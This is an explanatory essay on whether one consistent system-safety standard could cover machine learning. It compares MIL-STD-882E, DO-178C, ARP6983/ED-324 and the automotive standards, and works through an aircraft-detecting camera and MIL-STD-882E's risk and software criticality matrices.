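# Can there be a consistent system-safety standard for machine learning, and what would it have to contain?

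## What a system-safety standard does, and why machine learning strains it

System safety is the engineering discipline of identifying hazards in a whole system and removing them or reducing their risk. Engineers practise it in aviation, energy, medicine and the armed forces, where unsafe machine behaviour can kill people. They have written much of the practice into standards, which give buyers and regulators fixed criteria for judging the work. The main standards took shape before safety-critical equipment made much use of machine learning, in which software's behaviour comes from examples instead of instructions. Whether one consistent standard could cover such software depends partly on what the existing standards do.

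### Hazards, mishaps and risk

A motor-driven garage door can keep closing while somebody stands underneath it. That condition is a hazard, which the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E, defines as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury, damage or environmental harm. If the door comes down on a child, that event is a mishap, which other fields call an accident. A hazard can exist for twenty years without producing a mishap, and engineers can do something about the hazard.

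Severity is the size of the harm a mishap could cause, here a death. Probability is the likelihood that the mishap occurs, and risk combines the two. A light beam across the doorway that reverses the motor makes the mishap less probable but doesn't change its severity. A motor weak enough to stall against a small resistance reduces both the probability and the severity. The Department of Defense ranks remedies from most to least effective: a design without the hazard, design changes that lower the risk, protective devices such as the beam, warning devices such as a buzzer, and finally signs (such as a "keep clear" sticker), training and protective equipment.

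Some risk usually remains, and somebody has to accept it. MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. An official makes that decision, informed by the analysis.

The official needs grounds for trusting the analysis. Assurance provides them through planned work and evidence that justify confidence that a system does what it should and nothing dangerous. A wiring diagram, a log of several hundred test closings with a crate in the doorway, and a second engineer's review of the control program are all assurance, while the maker's statement that the beam works is only a claim. A door could be safe without this evidence, but people outside the factory would have little reason to believe it was.

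### Who writes the rules

A law binds everyone it covers. In civil aviation, legislatures pass the statutes, and regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draft the detailed regulations, which is slow. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and that the public comment period closed in March 2026. As of September 2026, the agency had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, which will fit the general rules to individual parts of aviation.

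A standard is a document in which a body sets out requirements or methods that others can follow and check. Industry writes most aviation standards by consensus, through RTCA and SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports close to 50 working groups and almost 150 standards in development. EUROCAE's artificial intelligence group has chairs from Airbus and Thales, and has worked as a joint committee with SAE since 2019, with contributions from regulators and academics. The committee's main task is ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for aeronautical systems that contain machine learning. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), one round of SAE balloting on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee at that time hoped to publish in June 2026. The group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the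 standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

In defence, the customer writes the standard. The US Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E becomes binding when a contract cites it, and if the contract names no particular tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory. The standard covers the whole system, including hardware, software, people and data, from design to disposal. Its process is to find hazards, rate their risk, reduce the risk, verify the reduction and have an authority accept the risk that remains. It contains no guidance on machine learning, as *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) pointed out while a revision was in progress.

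DO-178C covers only the software in airborne systems and equipment. RTCA published it in December 2011, and EUROCAE issued the equivalent ED-12C a month later. A safety analysis of the aircraft and its systems first assigns a development assurance level (DAL), from A, where a fault could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. DO-178C then sets out the objectives for that level, activities that can satisfy them, and the evidence the developer must produce.

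The "ARP" in ARP6983 stands for Aerospace Recommended Practice, and a recommended practice is a standards body's advice on a good way of doing something. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), a companion to the recommended practice for developing aircraft and their systems, reminds readers that its contents are recommendations and not regulatory requirements.

Advice of this kind gets its force when a regulator accepts it as a means of compliance, a way of meeting a legal requirement. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) does this for DO-178C, presenting it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software meets the airworthiness regulations. Applicants don't have to use it, but those who do must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart,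 adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and that the agency must approve it for each product. A company can therefore use its own method instead of DO-178C, but proving that the method is as good is expensive.

No standard for machine learning has this status yet. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how developers of the first airborne systems have had to negotiate with each regulator case by case. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, so they have a commercial interest in a common rule. They argue that without one, duplicated certification work would probably make the technology too expensive to use in aircraft.

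### Behaviour that comes from data

Suppose the maker of the garage door replaces the light beam with a camera. Developers collect training data, which are thousands of photographs of the doorway, each labelled "clear" or "blocked". A training program then adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the answers computed from them match the labels on nearly all the photographs. The result is a model. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, defines a model as f̂ : X → Y, an approximation to a function f that is too complex to program directly. For the door, X is the set of possible photographs and Y is the set of two answers. The training data are pairs (x, f(x) + δ), where δ is noise such as labelling mistakes. Engineers call this supervised learning because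 every example comes with its answer.

The developers also hold back a test set of examples not used in training, and they use the model's error rate on it to estimate its error rate on photographs in general. If they score many candidate models on the same test set and keep the best, the estimate will be too low, which is why Cima and colleagues want such comparisons carefully controlled. The estimate also applies only to photographs like those in the test set. If none of them show the doorway in snow, a good score doesn't indicate how well the model works when it snows.

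A frozen model does not change in service, while an adaptive one keeps adjusting its weights. The FAA calls these "learned" and "learning" AI, and plans to approve the learned kind first. The draft of ARP6983/ED-324 likewise covers only non-adaptive, supervised models.

A frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic, giving the same output every time for the same input, as The Air Current notes in its glossary of aviation AI terms. Bezzecchi and colleagues also insist that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Randomness is therefore mostly the wrong explanation for why frozen models strain a safety standard, though people often blame it. EUROCAE's page for its AI group attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, and Green quotes much the same complaint from a 2021 cover letter to the draft revision of MIL-STD-882.

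Machine learning strains such a standard because the system's behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules that a person wrote. With the light beam, a programmer can implement the requirement "reverse if anything blocks the doorway" in a line or two of code that reverses the motor when the beam breaks. An auditor can read the code, compare it with the requirement and confirm that some test exercises it. DO-178C and its companions depend on auditors being able to do this. With the camera, no line of code corresponds to a child. Training on the photographs produces weights that determine the behaviour but that a reader cannot interpret. The auditor can still examine the photographs, the training procedure and the test results, but these provide only indirect evidence of the rule the system follows.

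Opinions differ on how much has to change as a result. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's roadmap keeps existing methods except where they are clearly insufficient. The garage door example suggests that the two positions are closer than they sound. Replacing the beam with a camera changed neither the original hazard nor the severity of the mishap, but it did change the support for any claim about how probable the mishap is. On this view, most of the older system-safety vocabulary still applies, and the problem is mainly with assurance. However, the camera also introduces new causes of the old hazard, which an analyst used to looking only for broken parts may miss.

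### Three things "consistent" can mean

The least demanding kind of consistency is for documents to use the same terms for the same things. SAE and EUROCAE have partly done this for aviation with a joint taxonomy of AI techniques, which covers airborne and air-traffic systems, both crewed and uncrewed (EUROCAE, 2024). Agreeing on terms requires drafting and persuading committees to give up terms they prefer, but it does not determine how the agreed terms are then used.

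It is harder to get two competent analysts to reach the same result when they work separately on the same system. The Department of Defense says MIL-STD-882E aims to make hazard management more consistent across programs, but an agreed definition of probability is not enough to achieve that. Two analysts can both use "probability" correctly and still disagree about the garage door, because one pictures a house with toddlers and rates the mishap as likely to happen at some point in the door's life, while the other pictures a retired couple and rates it as remote. With the camera, they also have to judge how often a scene will be unlike its training photographs, and they may have no accident record to consult.

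If a car, an aircraft and a weapon each contain a learned function that could kill someone, one might expect their makers to need similarly strong evidence of safety. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) addresses a small part of the problem of making evidence comparable across industries. It applies a car-safety standard to military systems, on the ground that MIL-STD-882 barely defines specific mitigation strategies for each grade of risk. Regulators can disagree about evidence even within one industry. The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about the ARP6983/ED-324 draft because it emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model.

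A standard can be consistent in one of these senses but not the others. Two industries could share a glossary and still demand very different proof, and analysts inside one company could agree perfectly while using a vocabulary that nobody else uses. A proposed standard therefore needs three separate checks: comparing its terms with those of related standards, giving two analysts the same system to see whether they agree, and comparing evidence files from different industries.

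### A camera that detects other aircraft

The visual traffic detection system in Cima and colleagues' study is a better test of a standard than the garage door, which is too simple. Regulators have studied the detection system in detail. Existing collision-avoidance equipment relies on the other aircraft carrying complementary equipment, which many gliders and small drones lack. The visual system uses a camera, which requires no equipment on the other aircraft.

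The camera sits on the nose and takes 12-megapixel images. Ordinary software masks out any part of the aircraft itself that is in view and cuts each image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network, which is a model built from many layers of simple connected calculations, then processes the tiles. It is the only learned part of the system, and it outputs boxes around suspected aircraft, with a confidence for each category and for "no object". If the confidences are well calibrated, a result of 0.45 for fixed-wing aircraft, 0.45 for rotorcraft and 0.1 for no object means that something is very probably there and that the two types are equally likely.

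A single image is weak evidence, so a tracker links detections over time. It opens a tentative track at the first detection, confirms it if later images support it, and drops it otherwise. It can also extend a track through images in which the network missed the target. About once a second, the system reports the position, size and time to collision of each confirmed track. Pre-processing and tracking use conventional software, which Cima and colleagues defend on the grounds that it makes the safety analysis easier. The system is specified for use from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, in weather fit for visual flight and at least 300 feet above the ground.

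Cima and colleagues describe two uses for the same camera and network under the same operating conditions. In one, the output goes to a cockpit display and the pilot decides what to do. In the other, it goes to a flight computer that steers the aircraft away automatically. The hazards in the two uses are quite different, even if the error rate is the same. If the network misses a glider in the first use, the pilot is no worse off than without the system, provided the pilot has kept looking out of the window (people who come to trust a display may stop). In the second, nobody may be looking, and a false detection can start an unnecessary turn.

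Companies are working towards both uses. Daedalean and the American manufacturer Avidyne developed PilotEye, a product of this type, which according to Hughes can detect a Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, at two miles. If two aircraft are meeting head-on at 120 knots each, that leaves about 26 seconds. AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean was seeking certification from the FAA and EASA at DAL C, the middle of the scale, and expected it by the end of that year. Hughes says PilotEye will eventually connect to an autopilot for collision avoidance. The ARP6983/ED-324 draft, the one aviation standard now in preparation for machine learning, cannot be used for anything above DAL C. If the hazard analysis put the steering version at DAL A or B, the standard would not cover it.

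## Agreeing on what "safe", "hazard" and "failure" mean

An engineer who calls the aircraft-detecting camera safe could mean different things under different standards. Nearly all the standards define risk in much the same way, but they differ on which harms and causes count and on who decides how much risk is acceptable.

### What each definition counts

MIL-STD-882E contains the US military's definition of safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), is guidance for committees that write standards in any field. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles* (2018), covers electrical and electronic systems in cars. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a much wider definition for AI research.

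| Source | What "safety" means | Harms that count | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, MIL-STD-882E | Freedom from conditions that can cause harm; in practice, acceptable risk | Death, injury, illness, damage to equipment, property or the environment | A designated official |
| ISO/IEC, Guide 51 | Freedom from intolerable risk | Damage to health, property or the environment | Society, through its current values |
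| ISO, ISO 26262 | Absence of unreasonable risk | Physical injury or damage to people | Society, through its "valid moral concepts" |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Preventing or reducing harm from AI systems | Any, including bias, misuse and loss of control | Nobody in particular |

The military definition is the strictest as written, but almost no useful machine satisfies it, since even an aircraft with fuel in its tanks contains a condition that can cause death. MIL-STD-882E therefore gives safety work the more modest aim of achieving acceptable risk within the limits of cost, time and operational effectiveness. An official must accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it, and a representative of the users must agree if the risk is Serious or High. People who live under the flight path have no representative in this procedure. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for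 Autonomous Vehicles*, attribute this arrangement to the needs of combat, where an urgent capability can justify risks that would otherwise need more work.

Guide 51 and ISO 26262 define acceptable risk by society's values, so somebody has to interpret those values, either a committee that writes a limit into a standard or a manufacturer that does its own assessment. According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers tend to work through the hazards one at a time until none of them poses an unreasonable risk, and then treat the car as safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks, although many small risks could together make a car dangerous. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, covers the risk of the whole vehicle, but it lets the manufacturer define "safe" in its own safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

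Guide 51 also discourages the word "safe" because the public tends to take it to mean protection from every hazard. For example, ISO/IEC prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". ISO/IEC confirmed the guide in July 2025, so this advice still applies.

ISO 26262 has the narrowest scope. Its definition of harm excludes property damage, such as a car demolishing an empty bus shelter, and its definition of a hazard includes only those caused by malfunctioning behaviour. The standard also excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it, although much of the danger from a learned function arises under those conditions.

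AI researchers use "safety" for a wide range of problems, but they disagree about which ones it covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include work on biased decisions, leaked private data, terrorist misuse, and systems that act against human interests. They report that many researchers either reserve the term for catastrophes from future systems or treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

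In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to equating safety with "alignment", a system's conformity to human values and goals. Khlaaf treats such conformity as an ordinary system requirement, whereas safety concerns the harm that can follow even when the system meets it. For example, a self-driving car might be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. It could do this every time and still endanger the driver behind, so a matching safety requirement would forbid it to cross a lane boundary if that forces another road user to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared.

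A wide definition of harm makes hazard analysis harder to finish. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety engineers count physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm, but that it is unclear which events to treat as hazardous in the most capable AI systems. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people from the US Defense Department's AI office, tries to widen MIL-STD-882E without rewriting it. It replaces the standard's list of injuries and damage with "harm", defined as an undesirable impact on individuals, property, the environment, society or mission outcomes. Under that definition, a reconnaissance drone that returns without pictures has had a mishap. This blurs the difference between a dangerous system and an ineffective one, and an official deciding about risks to life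 probably needs that distinction.

### Koopman and Widen's case for redefining safety

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and William Widen of the University of Miami's law school argue that existing definitions of safety are no longer adequate for driverless cars. They start from incidents on American roads. In one, a car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but also struck the pedestrian. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. San Francisco's fire department also reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews, though nobody definitively showed that these had injured anyone. Some of the robotaxis had stopped because they couldn't handle a situation, which is a sensible way to avoid a crash but can block a fire engine.

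Koopman and Widen trace such incidents to duties that human drivers used to perform. Public roads may contain a very large number of individually rare dangers, so developers can't be sure they have found enough of them before release. The car also has to notice when it has left its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it should work, such as weather, light, place and traffic. This is difficult for a learned model. If few people in the training photographs wore yellow, the model may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. Human drivers also make allowances for others, for example by avoiding a street where a building is on fire.

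Law and ethics add limits that are hard to express as an amount of risk. Koopman and Widen imagine automation that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If pedestrians had been 20 of every 100 deaths, they would now be 40 of every 50. Many people would refuse to call that result safe, even though total risk had fallen by half.

They would therefore judge a system by whether it meets a set of safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders impose on risk or on other aspects of the system. One constraint would usually cap total risk. Others could cap the risk to a particular group, or forbid the car to break traffic law even where breaking it might prevent some collisions. "Loss" would include harm to society, and "risk" would cover patterns of losses as well as single ones. They also remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, so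 the maker has to address what happens when the car leaves its intended conditions.

Koopman and Widen argue that a standard's meaning should be explicit, rather than depend on a generous reading of the old definitions to get the same result, because companies interested mainly in compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest reading. That seems right. The proposal also handles the blocked fire engine and the pedestrian deaths better than ISO 26262 does.

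The weak point of Koopman and Widen's definitions is the word "stakeholders", since they don't say how to choose stakeholders or what to do when stakeholders' constraints conflict. For example, fire crews may want a stopped robotaxi to move out of the way, while pedestrians have good reason to want it to stay put after a collision. Two analysts with different lists of stakeholders could therefore disagree about whether the same car is safe. Koopman and Widen present the definitions as the start of a discussion.

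### Whether one wrong answer is a failure

Suppose the specification for an image-labelling network requires 99% accuracy, the network achieves it, and it then labels a glider as empty sky. Whether this is a failure depends on the definition. FAME's *Failure* (2025), an entry in a European vocabulary for automated driving, draws on ISO 26262 and defines failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. Under this definition the missed glider isn't a failure, because nothing in the network broke or stopped. The OPC Foundation reproduces the definition from IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 adapts for cars. That definition also includes operation "in any way other than as required", so the missed glider is a failure if the requirement is to detect every aircraft, but not if it is to detect at least 99 in 100. CIE's *failure*, an entry in an online vocabulary, excludes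 items that consist only of software.

The car industry has created a separate category for cases where nothing breaks but the function, as designed or trained, is not good enough for the situation. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) calls the cause a functional insufficiency, which it defines as a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition triggers it. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The system's low accuracy is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition.

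In the case of the missed glider, the label "empty sky" is an erroneous output, and the specification allowed for about ten of those in every thousand images. If the network is weak at picking out white wings against cloud, and that weakness can contribute to a collision, the weakness is a functional insufficiency. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) similarly gives an obstacle detector's insufficient detection rate, rather than a single miss, as its example of a functional insufficiency. If the tracker never confirms the glider and the aircraft flies on towards it, the avoidance function has failed in the IEC sense.

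Some doubt that functional insufficiencies need their own category. ISO concedes that they could count as systematic faults (faults in the design), but keeps them separate because they need different remedies. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes this separation because developers then have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had already argued that faults in a training set or learning algorithm can only raise the error rate, and that most software also fails by giving a wrong output for some input.

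This describes the symptom fairly, but repairing a network is different from repairing a conventional program. A programmer who finds a wrong output can usually correct the lines that produced it, whereas retraining a network to recognise one white glider may change its answers on thousands of other images. ISO's distinction is useful for that reason, although a single standard could contain both categories.

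### The aviation committee's view

The joint aviation committee of SAE International and EUROCAE presented its draft of ARP6983/ED-324 in August 2025. It treats a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. A correct model may still have open problem reports, which record known problems that the developers have not resolved.

There is good reason to treat the model as software. Khlaaf points out that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software fails because of its design. If a glider in one image is missed by a frozen network on suitable hardware, the network will miss it again in an identical image, so an engineer who blames the miss on random wear will look for the wrong cause.

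The network counts as correct because it met its 99% requirement, but an analyst calculating how often the aircraft will fail to avoid a glider must still include the other 1%. If the analyst assumes that correct software contributes no misses, the result will be too low. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) shows how the analyst could include them. It analyses an emergency braking system with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a dangerous event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The tree includes insufficient model performance as a separate cause from random hardware failure. Although the network's answer to any one image is fixed, a rate of misses still makes sense because the images it will receive vary.

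The committee's presentation also describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A model can still be either correct or not under this description, but only if "correct" means "wrong no more often than agreed", and few programmers would use the word that way. The agreed rate also holds only under particular conditions. With its weights unchanged, a model might miss one glider in a hundred over farmland and one in ten over snow. An assessor therefore learns little from a claim that the model is correct unless the claim includes the error rate and the conditions.

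### Trying the definitions on hard cases

Accidents often happen when everything in a system works as intended, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out. One American manufacturer programmed its driving system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and later had to recall it as a safety defect. The software did what its designers wanted, so there was no malfunction and, under ISO 26262, no hazard. ISO 21448 could treat the behaviour as an insufficiency of specification. The definitions of a hazard in MIL-STD-882E and Guide 51 cover it because they don't restrict the cause. Looking only for malfunctions can also mislead engineers about which parts matter for safety. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes perception errors with critical consequences in car components whose classification required only ordinary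 quality management.

MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an event that results in unintentional death, injury or damage, but it doesn't specify whose intention counts. This matters if somebody sticks a printed patch on a road sign to make a car's network misread it, because the attacker intends the crash and the car's owner doesn't. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional harm to safety and intentional harm to security. ISO likewise leaves attacks out of ISO 21448 and refers them to a cybersecurity standard, and the first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 will exclude information security.

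Khlaaf instead defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the system and security as protecting the system from its surroundings, so the patch concerns both. This works better for hazard analysis, because mud on the sign might expose the same weakness as the patch. Kapusta and colleagues describe how teams can miss that weakness when their work is strictly divided. Penetration testers look for known software vulnerabilities, a safety board checks the reliability of the mechanical parts, and neither group tries an altered image. Kapusta and colleagues drop the word "unintentional" from their definition of a mishap, which makes the crash the safety analyst's responsibility again.

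A single figure for average risk can hide a much higher risk to one group. A pedestrian detector might miss 0.5% of people in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population and 5.5% of people in the remaining tenth. Its overall miss rate would be 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%, which may be within the limit, but it would miss people in the smaller group eleven times as often. *Definitions*, a book chapter on the meaning of risk, discusses a definition that lists a separate value for each type of harm without assuming that the values are comparable. An analyst could also list a separate value for each group of people.

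Guide 51 partly addresses this by telling standards writers to consider the risk to different user groups, including vulnerable consumers. It defines vulnerability by age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. A construction worker in yellow has none of these characteristics and is at risk only because of what the training photographs left out. Koopman and Widen's "pattern of losses" would cover the worker.

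Their example of such a pattern is less conclusive. Eleven of the fire department's 74 reports came from the area around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district of San Francisco. The district is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, so the count alone doesn't show that robotaxis behaved worse there.

ISO 21448 discusses in some detail how misuse can result from overconfidence in a system. Its example is a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free highway assistant is steering. The sleeping driver doesn't cause the assistant's mistakes but can't correct them. If the car has a camera to check the driver's attention and it fails to detect that the driver is asleep, the standard also counts that as a functional insufficiency, so the designer can't simply blame the driver for foreseeable behaviour.

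US regulators reached a similar conclusion after at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which caused 15 injuries and one death. Koopman and Widen report that the recall responded to a pattern of losses rather than one reproducible defect. The system had done too little to keep drivers attentive or to stop them using it outside its intended conditions. For the camera that only feeds a cockpit display, a pilot who has stopped looking out of the window is the most likely reason a missed glider would lead to a collision. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 will not cover human factors, so an assessor would have to find guidance on this elsewhere.

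### What the aviation taxonomy settles

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6987, 2024), also published by EUROCAE as ER-027, is aviation's joint taxonomy of AI techniques, with particular attention to supervised learning. A shared taxonomy helps when a rule applies only to some techniques, as ARP6983/ED-324 will, because manufacturers and regulators must agree on whether a product contains one of them.

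SAE International states that the 25-page taxonomy is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations, and EUROCAE (2024) expects to keep updating it as the field develops. The taxonomy gives engineers a name for the network but leaves open whether a missed glider is a failure. Leaving out safety terms was reasonable, because the committee wants to avoid disturbing aviation's existing system-level standards. But engineers who use the taxonomy still have to decide what "correct" means for a model with an error rate.

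### The terms a common standard would have to fix

A common standard could let each industry define most terms, but it would have to define harm itself, because the definitions of hazard and risk depend on it. A list of harms would work better than a general phrase such as "undesirable impact", because an analyst would know when the search for hazards was complete. The list could include death, injury, illness and damage to property or the environment for every industry, and an industry could add others by name, such as psychological injury or unfair treatment.

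The standard should define a hazard as any condition that could lead to one of the listed harms, whatever the cause. The same analysis would then cover design decisions, attacks and operators who trust the system too much, even if different specialists dealt with them afterwards. The standard would also have to name the person or body that decides what risk is acceptable, and require that they see the risk to each affected group as well as the average risk. An auditor can check whether that happened, but not whether a manufacturer has interpreted society's values correctly.

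"Failure" is best used only when a function does not meet its requirement. An "erroneous output" would then be a single wrong answer, and a "functional insufficiency" would be a weakness in the design or training that can contribute to harm. The requirement for a learned function would have to include a permitted error rate and the conditions in which that rate applies. A network with 99% accuracy could then meet its requirement and still have known insufficiencies, which the hazard analysis would have to include.

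A person or a mechanism also has to keep the system within the conditions that its operational design domain permits. The aircraft-detecting camera is specified for use until an hour before sunset, and a pilot with a cockpit display can stop relying on it then. If the camera steers the aircraft and nobody is watching, the system itself must recognise when the light has become too poor and respond safely.

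## How MIL-STD-882E rates risk, and what it would need for machine learning

MIL-STD-882E's definition of software already covers trained networks. The definition includes both computer instructions and the data that enable a computer to do its work, and a network's weights are such data. A contractor fitting the aircraft-detecting camera to a military aircraft would therefore take it through the same process as any other software. Most of that process works, but problems start when the analyst has decided how critical the network is and looks up what work to do on it.

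### The eight elements

The Department of Defense lists the eight elements of the process in their usual order, though teams may need to repeat some. The program manager and the contractor first write down their approach, including how officials will accept risk. They then look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the interfaces with people and the conditions of use, drawing on accident records and experience with similar systems. One hazard for the camera is that the system fails to report an aircraft on a collision course. If the system can steer, another is an unnecessary turn close to the ground.

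The team next rates the severity and probability of the mishap that each hazard could cause. It lists possible remedies with the risk reduction it expects from each, and carries out the ones it chooses. It verifies that each remedy is in place and tests whether it works. An official accepts the remaining risk, and the program office keeps the analysis up to date for the rest of the system's life. A shared log, the hazard tracking system, records all of this for each hazard. If mishap reports later show that a risk is higher than the team thought, an official has to accept it again.

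The last element is already useful for machine learning. It requires the program office to consider changes in users, interfaces and mission profiles as well as equipment. Suppose a squadron whose camera uses a network trained on images of farmland moves to Alaska for the winter. The mission profile has changed, so the office should look at the risk again. But the standard doesn't require the office to compare the new scenery with the training images. An engineer who didn't know how the network had learned might see no reason to, because the aircraft, software and pilots haven't changed.

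### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

A hazard belongs in a severity category if it could lead to any one of the results in that row.

| Severity | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
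| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness costing at least one work day | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness costing no work days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The scale stops at a single death, so a collision between two single-seat gliders and a collision between two airliners are both Catastrophic.

Probability has six levels. The descriptions in the next table are mandatory unless the program gets approval for alternatives. The numbers are examples from an appendix.

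| Probability | Description for a single item | Example number |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to occur often in its life | 10⁻¹ or more |
| Probable (B) | Will occur several times in its life | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to occur sometime in its life | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely, but possible in its life | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻³ |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that one can assume it may not occur | Under 10⁻⁶ |
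| Eliminated (F) | Incapable of occurring | None |

A team can use level F only when the hazard no longer exists. Training, warnings and protective equipment can never justify using it. For the other levels, a matrix turns each pair of ratings into a level of risk.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
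| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A probability means little unless the analyst states the exposure it covers, such as one flight hour or an aircraft's service life. As an invented example, suppose an aircraft meets another on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours, its steering camera misses 2% of them, and nothing else prevents a collision. The probability of a collision is then 0.0001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, which is Remote by the standard's example numbers, so the risk is Serious. Over a service life of 10,000 flight hours, the probability is about 0.02, which is Probable, so the risk is High.

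The descriptions give yet another rating. Most people would call a mishap with a 2% chance of happening in an aircraft's whole life unlikely but possible, which makes it Remote, and few would say it "will occur several times". The Department of Defense partly addresses this by requiring every program to document its numerical definitions, so a reviewer can at least see which ones an analyst used.

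### Why software has its own route

The matrix works best for hardware, because software has no rate of random failure that engineers can measure. The Department of Defense calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and it rules out using historical data because most software is specific to its application. The department therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control.

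This reasoning fits a trained network less well than an ordinary program, because developers can measure how often the network misses aircraft in a test set. Even if that rate holds only for similar scenes, it is information about probability that the software tables don't use.

The analyst starts by choosing one of five software control categories.

| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
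| Autonomous (1) | Controls hardware that could affect safety, with no planned way for a person or another system to detect a problem and step in |
| Semi-Autonomous (2) | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information that an operator must act on at once |
| Redundant Fault Tolerant (3) | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent protection against each hazardous condition |
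| Influential (4) | Gives an operator safety-related information, but no operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap |
| No Safety Impact (5) | Neither controls such hardware nor supplies information that matters for safety |

The software safety criticality matrix then combines the control category with the mishap's severity to give a software criticality index from 1 to 5.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
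|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-Autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant Fault Tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No Safety Impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigor, which is the minimum analysis and testing that the software must receive.

| Index | What the program must analyse | Safety-specific testing | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
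|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In depth | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In depth | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In depth | Medium |
| 4 | Nothing further | Yes | Low |
| 5 | Nothing further | None | None |

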